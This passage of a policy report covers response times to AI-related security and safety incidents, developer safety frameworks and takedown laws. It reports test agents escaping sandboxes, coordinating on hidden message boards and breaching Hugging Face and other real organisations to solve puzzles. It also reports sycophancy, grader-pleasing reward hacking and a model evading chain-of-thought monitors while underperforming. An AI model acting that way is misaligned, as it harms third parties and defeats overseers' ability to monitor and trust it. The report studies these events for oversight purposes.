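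Security researchers disagree about whether the response was necessary. Hunt (2026) pointed out in *Weekly Update 527* that a huge number of neglected sites never got the patch, and that attackers would have taken them over if the flaws had been easy to exploit. This is a strong argument against crediting the warning with the good outcome. By 27 October, owners had patched only about 10 million of the 42 million PHP services on the internet, and most of the rest survived the first week unpatched. The argument is weaker as a criticism of CISA. When it had to decide on 21 October, it knew that working attacks existed but not how hard they would be to copy. The patch order seems reasonable in hindsight, since the danger was real. The shutdowns were closer to a false alarm, because they cost much more and the danger was smaller than people believed. The debate continued into December, when Irei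 (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

### A flaw that attackers' AI agents found

The PHP researchers told the maintainers first. In the next case, attackers had the flaw before any defender knew about it.

On 8 September 2026 an attacker began using AI agents to try to break into universities' servers in East Asia. The agents had a list of targets and were told only to gain control of them. Amazon, which later investigated, thinks with moderate confidence that the attacker has links to China. Most of the campaign failed. The agents spent about 16 hours on one university's database without success, and tried more than 30,000 password combinations on another server. The third target ran MONAI Label, an open-source tool for labelling medical images. The agents noticed that its upload feature let them write files where they shouldn't be able to. They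 went from mapping the application to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes, and eventually gained full control of it.

Amazon found the attacker's server on 10 September. *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attacker had left it open to the internet with no login, so anyone could read the agents' prompts and results. Amazon published its findings on 20 November. CISA listed the flaw on Monday 23 November and gave agencies until Thursday, Thanksgiving Day, to patch it.

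CISA's part took three days, but 74 days passed between Amazon's discovery and the listing. Researchers commonly hold back details until the maintainers have a fix, which may account for some of that time. Meanwhile, anyone running MONAI Label was exposed to a flaw that at least one attacker already knew about, and most users had no warning. A three-day deadline can't make up for that delay. The order also didn't apply to universities, which the attacker targeted, or to private hospitals.

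The discovery was also partly luck. If the attacker had put a password on the server, Amazon might never have read the logs, and CISA would have had nothing to list.

### Warnings from other governments

Other countries run similar systems, and in an emergency their agencies often publish at the same time. CISA's PHP advisory linked to guidance from its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, which together with the US make up the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing partnership. The Five Eyes countries had also issued a joint statement on 22 June 2026, twelve days after Directive 26-04. Joint statements have no legal force in any of the five countries, but they are useful because companies operating in several of them get the same advice.

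Agencies sometimes warn about an AI model itself, before anyone has used it to do harm. Ireland's *National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) statement on Anthropic’s Mythos Preview model*, from April 2026, is an early example. The agency said the model appeared to mark a significant change in how people find and fix flaws. But it could review only the technical material Anthropic had published, because the model wasn't available for independent testing. Agencies can issue such warnings very quickly, but the warnings' accuracy depends on the developer's own account.

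### The lattice cryptography result

Most of the encryption that protects internet traffic would fail against a large enough quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary computers. Nobody has built one that large, but an attacker can record encrypted data now and decrypt it once one exists, so governments want to replace the vulnerable methods early. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST published replacements. The two most important are ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures.

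Both rely on the difficulty of solving equations that contain small errors. The public key consists of a table of numbers *A* and a list *b*, where

*b* = *A*·*s* + *e* (mod *q*)

Here *s* is the secret, *e* is a list of small random errors, and "mod *q*" means keeping the remainder after dividing by *q*, which is 3,329 in ML-KEM. Anyone could find *s* with school algebra if *e* were left out. Because *e* is included, the best general attacks must search for an unusually short path between points in a lattice, a regular grid with hundreds of dimensions, and the work grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

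On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published papers describing a quantum algorithm that in theory solves this kind of problem faster than any previous method. Unreleased Claude models produced the research. The speedup applies as the problem gets larger and larger, and is little guide to the algorithm's speed at the sizes people actually use.

For example, suppose an old method needs 2^*n* steps to solve a problem of size *n*, and a new one needs 10^301 × *n* steps. The new method is faster once *n* passes about 1,010, and its lead then grows without limit. But at *n* = 500, the old method needs about 10^150 steps and the new one more than 10^303, so the new method is far slower and neither would ever finish.

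Anthropic's result is of this kind. Otto (2026) explains in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that, at the sizes in the real standards, the new method is much slower than known attacks, which are themselves far too slow to matter. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, calculated that breaking the encryption in use today with the new method would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long. By comparison, NIST designed the smallest version of ML-KEM to be about as hard to break as a standard cipher that takes a 44-digit number of operations to break. In Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026), an MIT cryptographer estimated that the attack would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth".

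Nobody could use Anthropic's method to read an encrypted message, even with a quantum computer of any plausible size, but it weakened the reason for trusting the standards. Nobody has proved that lattice problems are hard. Cryptographers believe they are because many people have looked for good attacks and failed, and now an AI system has found a better one than they did, at least on paper. The review group thought it reasonable to expect improvements and left open whether they would ever make an attack practical. Anthropic said it was somewhat less confident in the mathematics over the long run but still considered the two standards among the strongest available.

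This was the second such result in four months. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July the company's researchers used the Mythos Preview model to significantly weaken HAWK, another signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. That disclosure was easier to handle because no production system depended on HAWK.

### What governments said on 2 December

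Anthropic had sent drafts to the US government and independent cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publication. This gave officials time to prepare but also let rumours spread. On Saturday 28 November the Guardian reported that AI labs were holding significant findings that might upend the security of the entire internet, and people spent the weekend speculating that a lab had broken widely used encryption.

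The official responses came on Wednesday 2 December, two days after publication and 16 days after the drafts. The NSA, which sets the rules for US national security systems, told the owners and suppliers of those systems to list where they use public-key cryptography, identify equipment that can't take updates, and move web services to TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that secures web traffic. The NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", but asked industry to upgrade quickly. The head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, Richard Horne, said organizations with sensitive data or critical systems should speed up, and recommended "a measured approach" for most others. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) lists Amazon, Apple and OpenAI among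 the companies that joined the call to move fast.

Urging people to adopt post-quantum standards faster still makes sense after the discovery of a weakness in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which are central to the government's new encryption suite, because the older methods are in a worse position. Cryptographers have known since the 1990s how a large quantum computer would break the older methods, while the new attack on lattices wouldn't work on any machine that anyone could build. Web browsers also commonly combine ML-KEM with an older method, so an attacker has to break both. NIST has alternatives that don't depend on lattices, too. It has chosen HQC as a backup for key exchange and already has a signature standard of another type. Three other papers that Anthropic released the same day strengthened confidence in a slower alternative.

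The more lasting advice was to build systems whose cryptography is easy to replace, a property called crypto-agility, so that organizations don't need to know in advance which algorithm will fail.

### A warning in days, a migration in years

The advisories could not make anyone's data safer in December. That depends on the move to quantum-resistant encryption, and Otto (2026) gives the dates in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. An executive order earlier in 2026 had already moved federal agencies' deadline for finishing the transition from 2035 to 2030, and Google has set itself a 2029 target.

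| Case | Clock starts | Measure | Response time | Time to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHP flaws | Public disclosure, 21 October | CISA advisory | Same day | Voluntary |
| PHP flaws | Public disclosure, 21 October | KEV listing | 5 days | 3 days |
| MONAI Label | Amazon's discovery, 10 September | KEV listing | 74 days | 3 days |
| Lattice result | Drafts sent, 16 November | NSA advisory and joint statement | 16 days | Until 2030 for federal agencies, under an earlier order |

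The difference comes from the work involved. The PHP fix was a single update to one program, and the maintainers had prepared it in advance. Replacing cryptography means finding everywhere it is used, including in old industrial equipment and suppliers' products. Both ends of a connection have to support the new method before either can drop the old one, and some systems can't switch until their owners replace the hardware.

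A short deadline would therefore achieve little here. The useful steps an organization can take within days are the early ones, such as making the inventory and asking its suppliers about their plans. If somebody found a practical attack on ML-KEM, officials could again warn everyone within days, but most organizations would probably need years to respond.

### What the warnings cost

Public confusion is the best-documented error in the lattice case. The joint statement denied an immediate and widespread threat, yet described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The two are consistent, since the first is about the present and the second about the future, but many people read only headlines. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, opened by reporting the government's view that AI models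 were getting closer to cracking modern encryption, while the experts in the same article saw no evidence that AI had cracked it. Nobody seems to have measured how many businesses misunderstood. The confusion probably did little harm compared with the PHP shutdowns, because few organizations can change their cryptography in a panic.

Rushed patches can cause new problems. In May 2022 Microsoft fixed a Windows flaw that attackers were using, and CISA added it to the KEV catalogue. Installing the update on servers that manage logins could stop people logging in. CISA corrected this within days by removing the flaw from the catalogue on 13 May, and restored it on 1 July with instructions for avoiding the problem. Agencies therefore had no binding deadline to fix the flaw for seven weeks, even though attackers were exploiting it.

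Faulty updates can also spread widely. In July 2024 a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. No government had ordered that update, so the crash wasn't a failure of the warning system, but it shows what can go wrong when a change reaches millions of machines without enough testing. A three-day deadline leaves agencies less time to test a patch before installing it. No comparable count of websites broken by the PHP patches seems to exist.

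Warning fatigue is harder to measure. It could explain why the share of KEV flaws that were fully fixed fell from 38% to 26%, but a simpler possible explanation is that the number of flaws is growing faster than the staff available to fix them. The fall also came before the warnings of late 2026, which could worsen fatigue. Jones noted that the security community came under more scrutiny in October because the attacks it had warned about were slow to appear. The lattice advisories followed six weeks later, again with no immediate harm.

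Directive 26-04 partly addresses warning fatigue by letting agencies postpone fixing most flaws and concentrate on a few. This depends on few flaws falling under the three-day deadline. If AI keeps increasing the number of flaws that attackers can exploit automatically, more will qualify for that deadline, and agencies will again have more urgent warnings than they can act on.

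## Get the developer to act

A security advisory leaves the repair to whoever runs the software, but usually only the developer can fix a danger in a chatbot or frontier model. The developer can often do so within hours because it needs no statute or hearing. It still needs time to decide, so outsiders who want a quick response mostly have to influence that decision.

Developers have quickly changed their products or methods after incidents became public. They have also acted quickly when tests suggested that a model had reached a capability they had named in advance in their safety frameworks, which are published policies linking capabilities to safeguards.

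### Complaints, a lawsuit and a shooting

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users quickly noticed that it flattered them and praised obviously bad ideas. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. It could move that fast because it still had the old version and ran the model on its own servers. OpenAI later admitted that some expert testers had found the new model slightly off before launch, but it went ahead because its automated tests and user trials had looked good.

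Parental controls took longer because OpenAI had to build them. On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company. OpenAI acknowledged the same day that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations and said parental controls were coming. It launched them on 29 September, 34 days after the lawsuit. Parents can set quiet hours, switch off some features and receive an alert if the system detects signs of serious distress. But the teenager has to agree to link the accounts and can later unlink them, so the controls mainly help families who already cooperate.

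The third case was about when OpenAI reports users to the police. On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account the previous June over violent content. Staff had considered telling the police but decided that the chats didn't show a credible and imminent threat. The *Wall Street Journal* reported this on 20 February, and Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned the company. On 26 February OpenAI told him that it had loosened its criteria for contacting the police and would set up a direct line to Canadian police. It said it would have reported the account under the new criteria. Seven families have since sued OpenAI for failing to report the chats, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*.

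Nobody outside OpenAI can see which accounts the company decides not to report, whereas anyone could check that GPT-4o had stopped flattering people. Looser reporting criteria will also cause more false alarms, such as police visits to people who were venting or writing fiction.

Public criticism can work even faster when the company only has to change what it tells users. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards that could silently downgrade a user's request on national security grounds. By 11 June, after a backlash, it had promised that Claude would tell users when this happened (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

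### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest incidents of 2026 happened inside the companies' own tests. OpenAI tests its models' hacking ability with security puzzles in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that are supposed to have no internet access. The models could reach one service outside the sandbox, an internal repository called Artifactory, to install software packages.

OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another in the Artifactory repository on 12 May 2026, and some discovered that they could also use it to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an OpenAI team saw signs of both in late May, but the leaders who handled the next stage didn't know how significant the signs were. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and testing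 resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board.

Most of the agents were stuck on ExploitGym, a set of 898 puzzles, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the puzzles discussed on the board. The agents looked for answers elsewhere. On 9 July one broke into an application that a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal Labs. *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026) confirmed the breach later that month. From 10 July agents used login credentials they had found online, together with several previously unknown flaws, to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and its staff linked it to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21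 July.

Once OpenAI understood the incident, it reacted quickly. It began stopping the test runs on 19 July, suspended research in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet, and locked away the model that had led the attack. It also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, 38 days after the disclosure.

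The new rules require a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that now check the actions and reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it uses tools in training or testing. This monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it checks. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they should pause the activity.

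Before the incident, OpenAI ran similar monitors on many training runs, but not on these tests. It replayed the events through its current system and found that the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The company had the information and most of the tools in time, but nobody had the job of putting them together. About eight weeks passed between the first sighting in late May and the alarm.

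### Anthropic reviews its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents. Two days later, on 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing its test records and stopped all its cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs. They tried to notify the three affected organizations on 27 July but could reach only two, and published their findings on 30 July.

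The cause was simpler than at OpenAI. A contractor's test environment had internet access that nobody had noticed, although Claude's instructions stated that it had none. In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Opus 4.7 took credentials and several hundred rows of data from that company, continuing even after it recognized that the system was real. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An unreleased model broke into a third company but stopped on its own once it concluded that the target was real.

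The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and neither of the two organizations Anthropic reached had noticed anything. Without OpenAI's disclosure, they might still not know.

Anthropic went further in August, after UK AISI reported what Mythos 5 had done in AISI's tests. Anthropic stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks and built a monitor that blocks an action when a model seems to be trying to escape a test. It also asked outside testers to check that each sandbox is sealed and to give models explicit limits. Most of the training had resumed by the time Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced the pause on 31 August. OpenAI had also announced its two-week pause after it ended, so outsiders had to rely on both companies' accounts of what had stopped and for how long.

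| Case | Public trigger | Company's action | Days | Earlier sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o | Update, 25 April 2025 | Rollback began, 28 April | 3 | Testers' doubts before launch |
| Parental controls | Lawsuit, 26 August 2025 | Launch, 29 September | 34 | Raine's death in April |
| Tumbler Ridge | Press report, 20 February 2026 | New police criteria announced, 26 February | 6 | Account ban in June 2025 |
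| OpenAI's agents | Hugging Face's announcement, 16 July 2026 | Tests stopped, 19 July | 3 | Staff saw messages in late May |
| Anthropic's agents | OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July 2026 | Tests stopped, 23 July | 2 | First break-ins in April, unnoticed |

OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm in July, so the three days in OpenAI's row show the order of events more than any effect of publicity. In every row, the company's response looks much slower when measured from the earlier sign.

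### How thresholds, tests and safeguards fit together

A safety framework such as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is supposed to make the company act before anything goes wrong. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company tracks three areas in which AI could cause such harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level makes an existing route to severe harm easier, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could open a new route, and needs adequate safeguards during development.

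OpenAI first runs automated tests, with a passing score set in advance, to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold. It may then bring in human experts for a closer look. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best available tools, because a determined attacker might manage to do the same. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since people keep finding ways to improve a model's performance after release.

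An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the results and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. It then reads a second report on the safeguards and recommends whether to go ahead. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outside experts may advise but have no vote.

This could save a lot of time in an emergency because people have already settled what to do. It works only if the safeguards are also ready.

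### Anthropic's precautionary step in May 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs) modelled on the safety levels of biology laboratories. It required ASL-3 safeguards once a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make or obtain biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic first applied them on 22 May 2025, the day it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. The rating required two sets of measures. Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers in real time and block a narrow range of help with weapons. It also made the model's weights harder to steal, for instance by limiting how much data could leave the systems that held them.

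The response time was effectively zero because Anthropic had spent months preparing the safeguards, which took effect when the model was released. Nobody knows whether the measure was a false alarm, because nobody showed that the model was dangerous without it. The safeguards probably blocked some questions from legitimate biologists, but that harm is small next to the one the rule was meant to prevent. Acting on "we cannot rule it out" is reasonable when the precautions do so little harm, but it is harder to justify when the precaution is not releasing the model at all.

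### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public because it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to selected companies, including Apple and Goldman Sachs, so that defenders could fix their systems first.

Anthropic's policy had no formal cyber threshold comparable to the one for weapons, and the company said this decision did not come from the policy. Its biggest sacrifice for the sake of restraint therefore depended on its managers' judgement, and they could have decided otherwise without breaking any commitment.

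A few members of a private online forum got around the restriction on the day of the announcement and had been using the model regularly since, though not for hacking, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*). The public learned of the access two weeks after the announcement. It apparently caused no harm, but if hobbyists could get in, a foreign intelligence service probably could too.

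The White House then asked Anthropic not to give more organizations access. Transformer notes that officials had no specific legal power to insist and that Anthropic could in theory have refused. Dean Ball, who used to advise the Trump administration on AI, called the result an "informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Officials could ask Anthropic to keep the release restricted only because it had begun that way.

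### OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra

On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model, and it announced this the next day. Under its framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out novel attacks on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest released model, as High.

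Under the framework, OpenAI was to halt further development in this case until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model got that far, but it apparently hadn't, since it was still promising a revision on 18 August.

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company introduced stricter rules for isolating Astra, limiting its network access and protecting its weights. It paused activities that didn't yet meet the rules and let the others continue. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. This could be seen as compliance, since OpenAI was specifying the standard as it went along, or as a weaker version of "halt". The wording allows both readings, and OpenAI itself decided which one to apply.

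The evidence for the rating grew stronger during August. Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws, but it might have seen some answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and Astra did far better on it than Sol. During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In sessions with experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when the computer's browser opened a file. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

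OpenAI released the model two days later, 27 days after the first announcement. At first, it gave the most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for Sol. In tests that imitated the Hugging Face incident, Sol targeted the surrounding infrastructure 56% of the time without its normal safeguards, and Astra never did.

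However, Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, the working notes that OpenAI's monitors read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded, including while deliberately underperforming on a test. OpenAI stresses that testers had asked for this and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. Still, monitoring was one of the main safeguards for the Critical rating, and it had become less reliable.

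OpenAI warned that the new checks would sometimes slow or stop ordinary users' legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

### Why a company can act sooner than a regulator

The best argument for voluntary commitments is that a company can act on evidence that would never satisfy a court. A regulator normally has to show which law applies and give reasons that survive a challenge. Anthropic could apply ASL-3 because it was unsure whether the model needed it, and OpenAI could restrict work on Astra the morning after its conclusion.

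The developer also sees problems that outsiders can't. In February 2026 Anthropic's staff noticed that a model in training had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer, a sign that it was learning to please its graders instead of doing the task. They discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier version. In April they froze changes to their training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. The public learned of both at the end of August. An inspector would have needed access to the training run to order either step.

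Yet good information didn't lead to action at OpenAI in late May, or when testers had doubts about GPT-4o. Companies act much more reliably once a problem is public, when delay loses them customers or encourages legislation. Within ten days of OpenAI's disclosure, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to question how rigorously the company secured and monitored its tests.

### Why the commitments may not hold

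OpenAI itself decided that Astra was Critical, what that rating required, and, 27 days later, that its safeguards were good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, had already described the level of assurance needed against misuse as very unclear. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge called OpenAI's August pause "the case for safety by press release", according to the technology site tbreak. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was very happy to see the pause but added that the follow-through would matter.

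The company can also rewrite the policy. In its original framework, Anthropic promised to pause training if it could not make a model safe enough. It dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made little sense to make "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", as Firstpost reported. OpenAI's framework explicitly allows the company to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

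The exception is easier to defend than it looks, because a careful company's refusal to sell a dangerous capability protects few people if a careless company already offers it. But each company can see itself as the careful one and the others as the reason to hurry.

Six months after dropping its promise, Anthropic paused part of its training anyway. Public embarrassment seems to have done more than the written policy. It may also have helped that OpenAI paused at about the same time, so neither lost much ground to the other. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's pause and argued that what matters is whether developers give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautioned that nothing guaranteed they would, and noted that several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had recently left. Anthropic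 wants the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way of slowing down together.

So far the frameworks have made companies add safeguards but have not visibly made one give up a product. Opus 4 came out with its safeguards on the day of its rating, and Astra came out within a month. The safeguards may have been ready in time, which is how the system should work. But nobody has seen what a company does under its framework when it can't make a model safe within a few weeks.

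### Where the law now enforces frameworks

California was the first US state to make such promises binding. Its law, SB 53, sets deadlines for incident reports and requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer may change its framework, but must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

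The first public accusation came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated High for cyber capability. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. For a model with that rating, the framework lists safeguards against misalignment (the model itself taking harmful actions) before large-scale internal use. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous. The text gives some support to both sides, because it lists the safeguard without any condition but mentions long-range autonomy in the neighbouring description of the risk.

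New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty when it takes effect. In the EU, developers that signed the Code of Practice have agreed to write and follow a safety framework, and METR (2025) has published a sample based mainly on the Code's safety chapter. The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act's underlying duty to assess and reduce serious risks is binding. The European Commission can fine a developer that neglects it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

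These laws remove one objection, since a company can no longer quietly ignore its published policy. But they mostly let the company choose the thresholds and decide when a model has reached them. California's maximum fine is also small compared with what a month's delay could cost a leading developer.

Enforcement may lead developers to make weaker promises. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that they match state law and what the company tells Congress and regulators. A lawyer reviewing a draft framework after the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute would probably scrutinize a word like "halt".

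## Remove harmful content by a deadline

A developer can change a model, but it can't recall the images, videos and posts people have already made with it, most of which are on other companies' platforms. Takedown laws require platforms to remove unlawful content within a fixed time, sometimes as short as an hour, after receiving a notice or an order. These laws usually cover both real and AI-made material.

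### From notice to removal

The US Take It Down Act deals with intimate images that someone has published without the consent of the person shown, including fakes that a reasonable person couldn't tell from a real picture. U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) sets out the procedure:

- Notice: the person in the image, or a representative, sends the platform a signed request. It says where the image is, states a good-faith belief that the person didn't consent to its publication, and gives contact details.
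- Check: the platform decides whether the request is valid. The Act doesn't say how.
- Removal: within 48 hours of receiving a valid request, the platform removes the image and makes reasonable efforts to remove any known identical copies.
- Penalty: the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can seek up to $53,088 for each violation.

The Act gives the person who posted the image no right of appeal. Under US copyright law, the older model for such systems, a poster can appeal by sending a counter-notice, and the platform then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the claimant sues.

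Takedown is fast because legislators set the duty, the deadline and the penalty before any notice arrives. It has all four features that might explain quick action: an existing legal power, a single party that has to act, no consultation, and a simple step to comply. The platform also makes the first decision, so the victim doesn't have to wait for an agency to investigate.

The Act encourages platforms to remove too much, because it protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith, while a platform that leaves an unlawful one up risks a fine. Suppose a post is worth $1 to the platform. If the platform expected the maximum fine of $53,088 for every wrong refusal, it would do better to delete the post whenever the chance that the request was valid exceeded one in 53,088. Even if the FTC caught only one wrong refusal in a thousand, the break-even chance would be about 2%.

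### Four laws and their deadlines

| Law | Who can start a removal | Deadline | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | The person shown, or a representative | 48 hours | Up to $53,088 per violation |
| India's IT Rules, amended in 2026 | Officials and courts; users, for intimate images and deepfakes | 3 hours after an order; 2 hours after a complaint | Loss of legal immunity for users' posts |
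| EU terrorist-content regulation | National authorities | 1 hour after an order | Up to 4% of worldwide turnover for persistent failures |
| EU Digital Services Act | Anyone | None fixed | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

The EU's one-hour rule has safeguards, though the careful checking happens after the content comes down. An authority sending its first order to a company must explain the procedure at least 12 hours beforehand, except in an emergency. If the order comes from another EU country, the authority in the company's home country has 72 hours to review it and can cancel it. Companies and users can also challenge an order in the courts of the country that issued it, according to *Regulating online terrorist content*.

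The Digital Services Act covers every kind of illegal content. Anyone can send a host a notice, which the host must handle promptly, carefully and objectively, but the Act sets no deadline in hours. A host that ignores a notice loses its immunity from liability for that item if the illegality is obvious without detailed legal analysis. A host that removes content must tell the poster why. Except on the smallest platforms, users then have six months to complain to the platform and can also take the dispute to an independent body.

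### The years behind each deadline

A law that makes platforms act on a notice within hours can take almost two years to come into force. Senator Ted Cruz unveiled the Take It Down Act on 18 June 2024, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. Platforms then had a year to prepare, so their duty began 700 days after Cruz unveiled the bill. The criminal ban on publishing nonconsensual intimate images applied as soon as Trump signed.

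The European laws took longer to take effect. The Commission proposed the terrorist-content regulation in September 2018. Legislators passed it in 2021, and it applied from 7 June 2022, as The Brussels Times' *Online terrorist content to be removed within hour under new EU regulation* reported. The Digital Services Act took a little over three years, from December 2020 to February 2024.

India was much quicker because its electronics ministry only had to amend rules under a statute from 2000. The ministry published a draft in October 2025 and the final version on 10 February 2026, which took effect on 20 February. The most important change, the three-hour deadline, wasn't in the draft, according to Telecom Live's *Social media firms must remove ‘unlawful, hurtful’ content within three hours*. Nobody had a chance to comment on it, and platforms had ten days to prepare.

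### First results in the United States and Europe

The FTC's chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, the week before the platform duty began. The agency opened a complaints website on 19 May 2026 (FTC, 2026). A day later it warned 12 sites offering "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, that they appeared to have no process for removal requests. In September it was still explaining to the public how to report a platform that misses the 48-hour deadline. It apparently hadn't sued any platform under the Act by early December.

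Criminal enforcement has produced more visible results. NCOSE's *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), from a group that campaigned for the law, reports that the first conviction came in April, when James Strahler pleaded guilty to publishing AI-made images. Federal authorities later seized two websites, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com. Neither case tested the duty to remove content within 48 hours. It is too early to say how well platforms comply, since the FTC mostly hears from people whose requests failed.

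European authorities have sparingly used their power to order content removed within an hour. By the end of 2023, 23 member states had named an authority to issue these orders, and those authorities had issued about 350, according to *Report on the Dissemination of Terrorist Content Online* (Pingen, 2024). That is about 18 a month across the EU. The Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation* reports that the Irish police issued one order in 2025 and that the content was removed. The numbers are likely low in part because police can also informally ask a platform to check a post against its own rules, as Europol has done for years.

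Removal orders can be unfair even when there are few of them. FRA, the EU's fundamental-rights agency, found that authorities' and platforms' moderation of terrorist content can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right material often gets less scrutiny.

### India's three-hour rule and its automatic copies

India has gone furthest with short deadlines. Platforms now have three hours, down from 36, to obey a government or court order, according to ThePrint's *36-hr takedown window cut to 3 hrs* (2026). Telecom Live's *Just two hours* (2026) reports that they have two hours, down from 24, to act on complaints about intimate images and deepfakes. A platform that fails to comply risks losing its "safe harbour", which is its immunity from liability for what users post.

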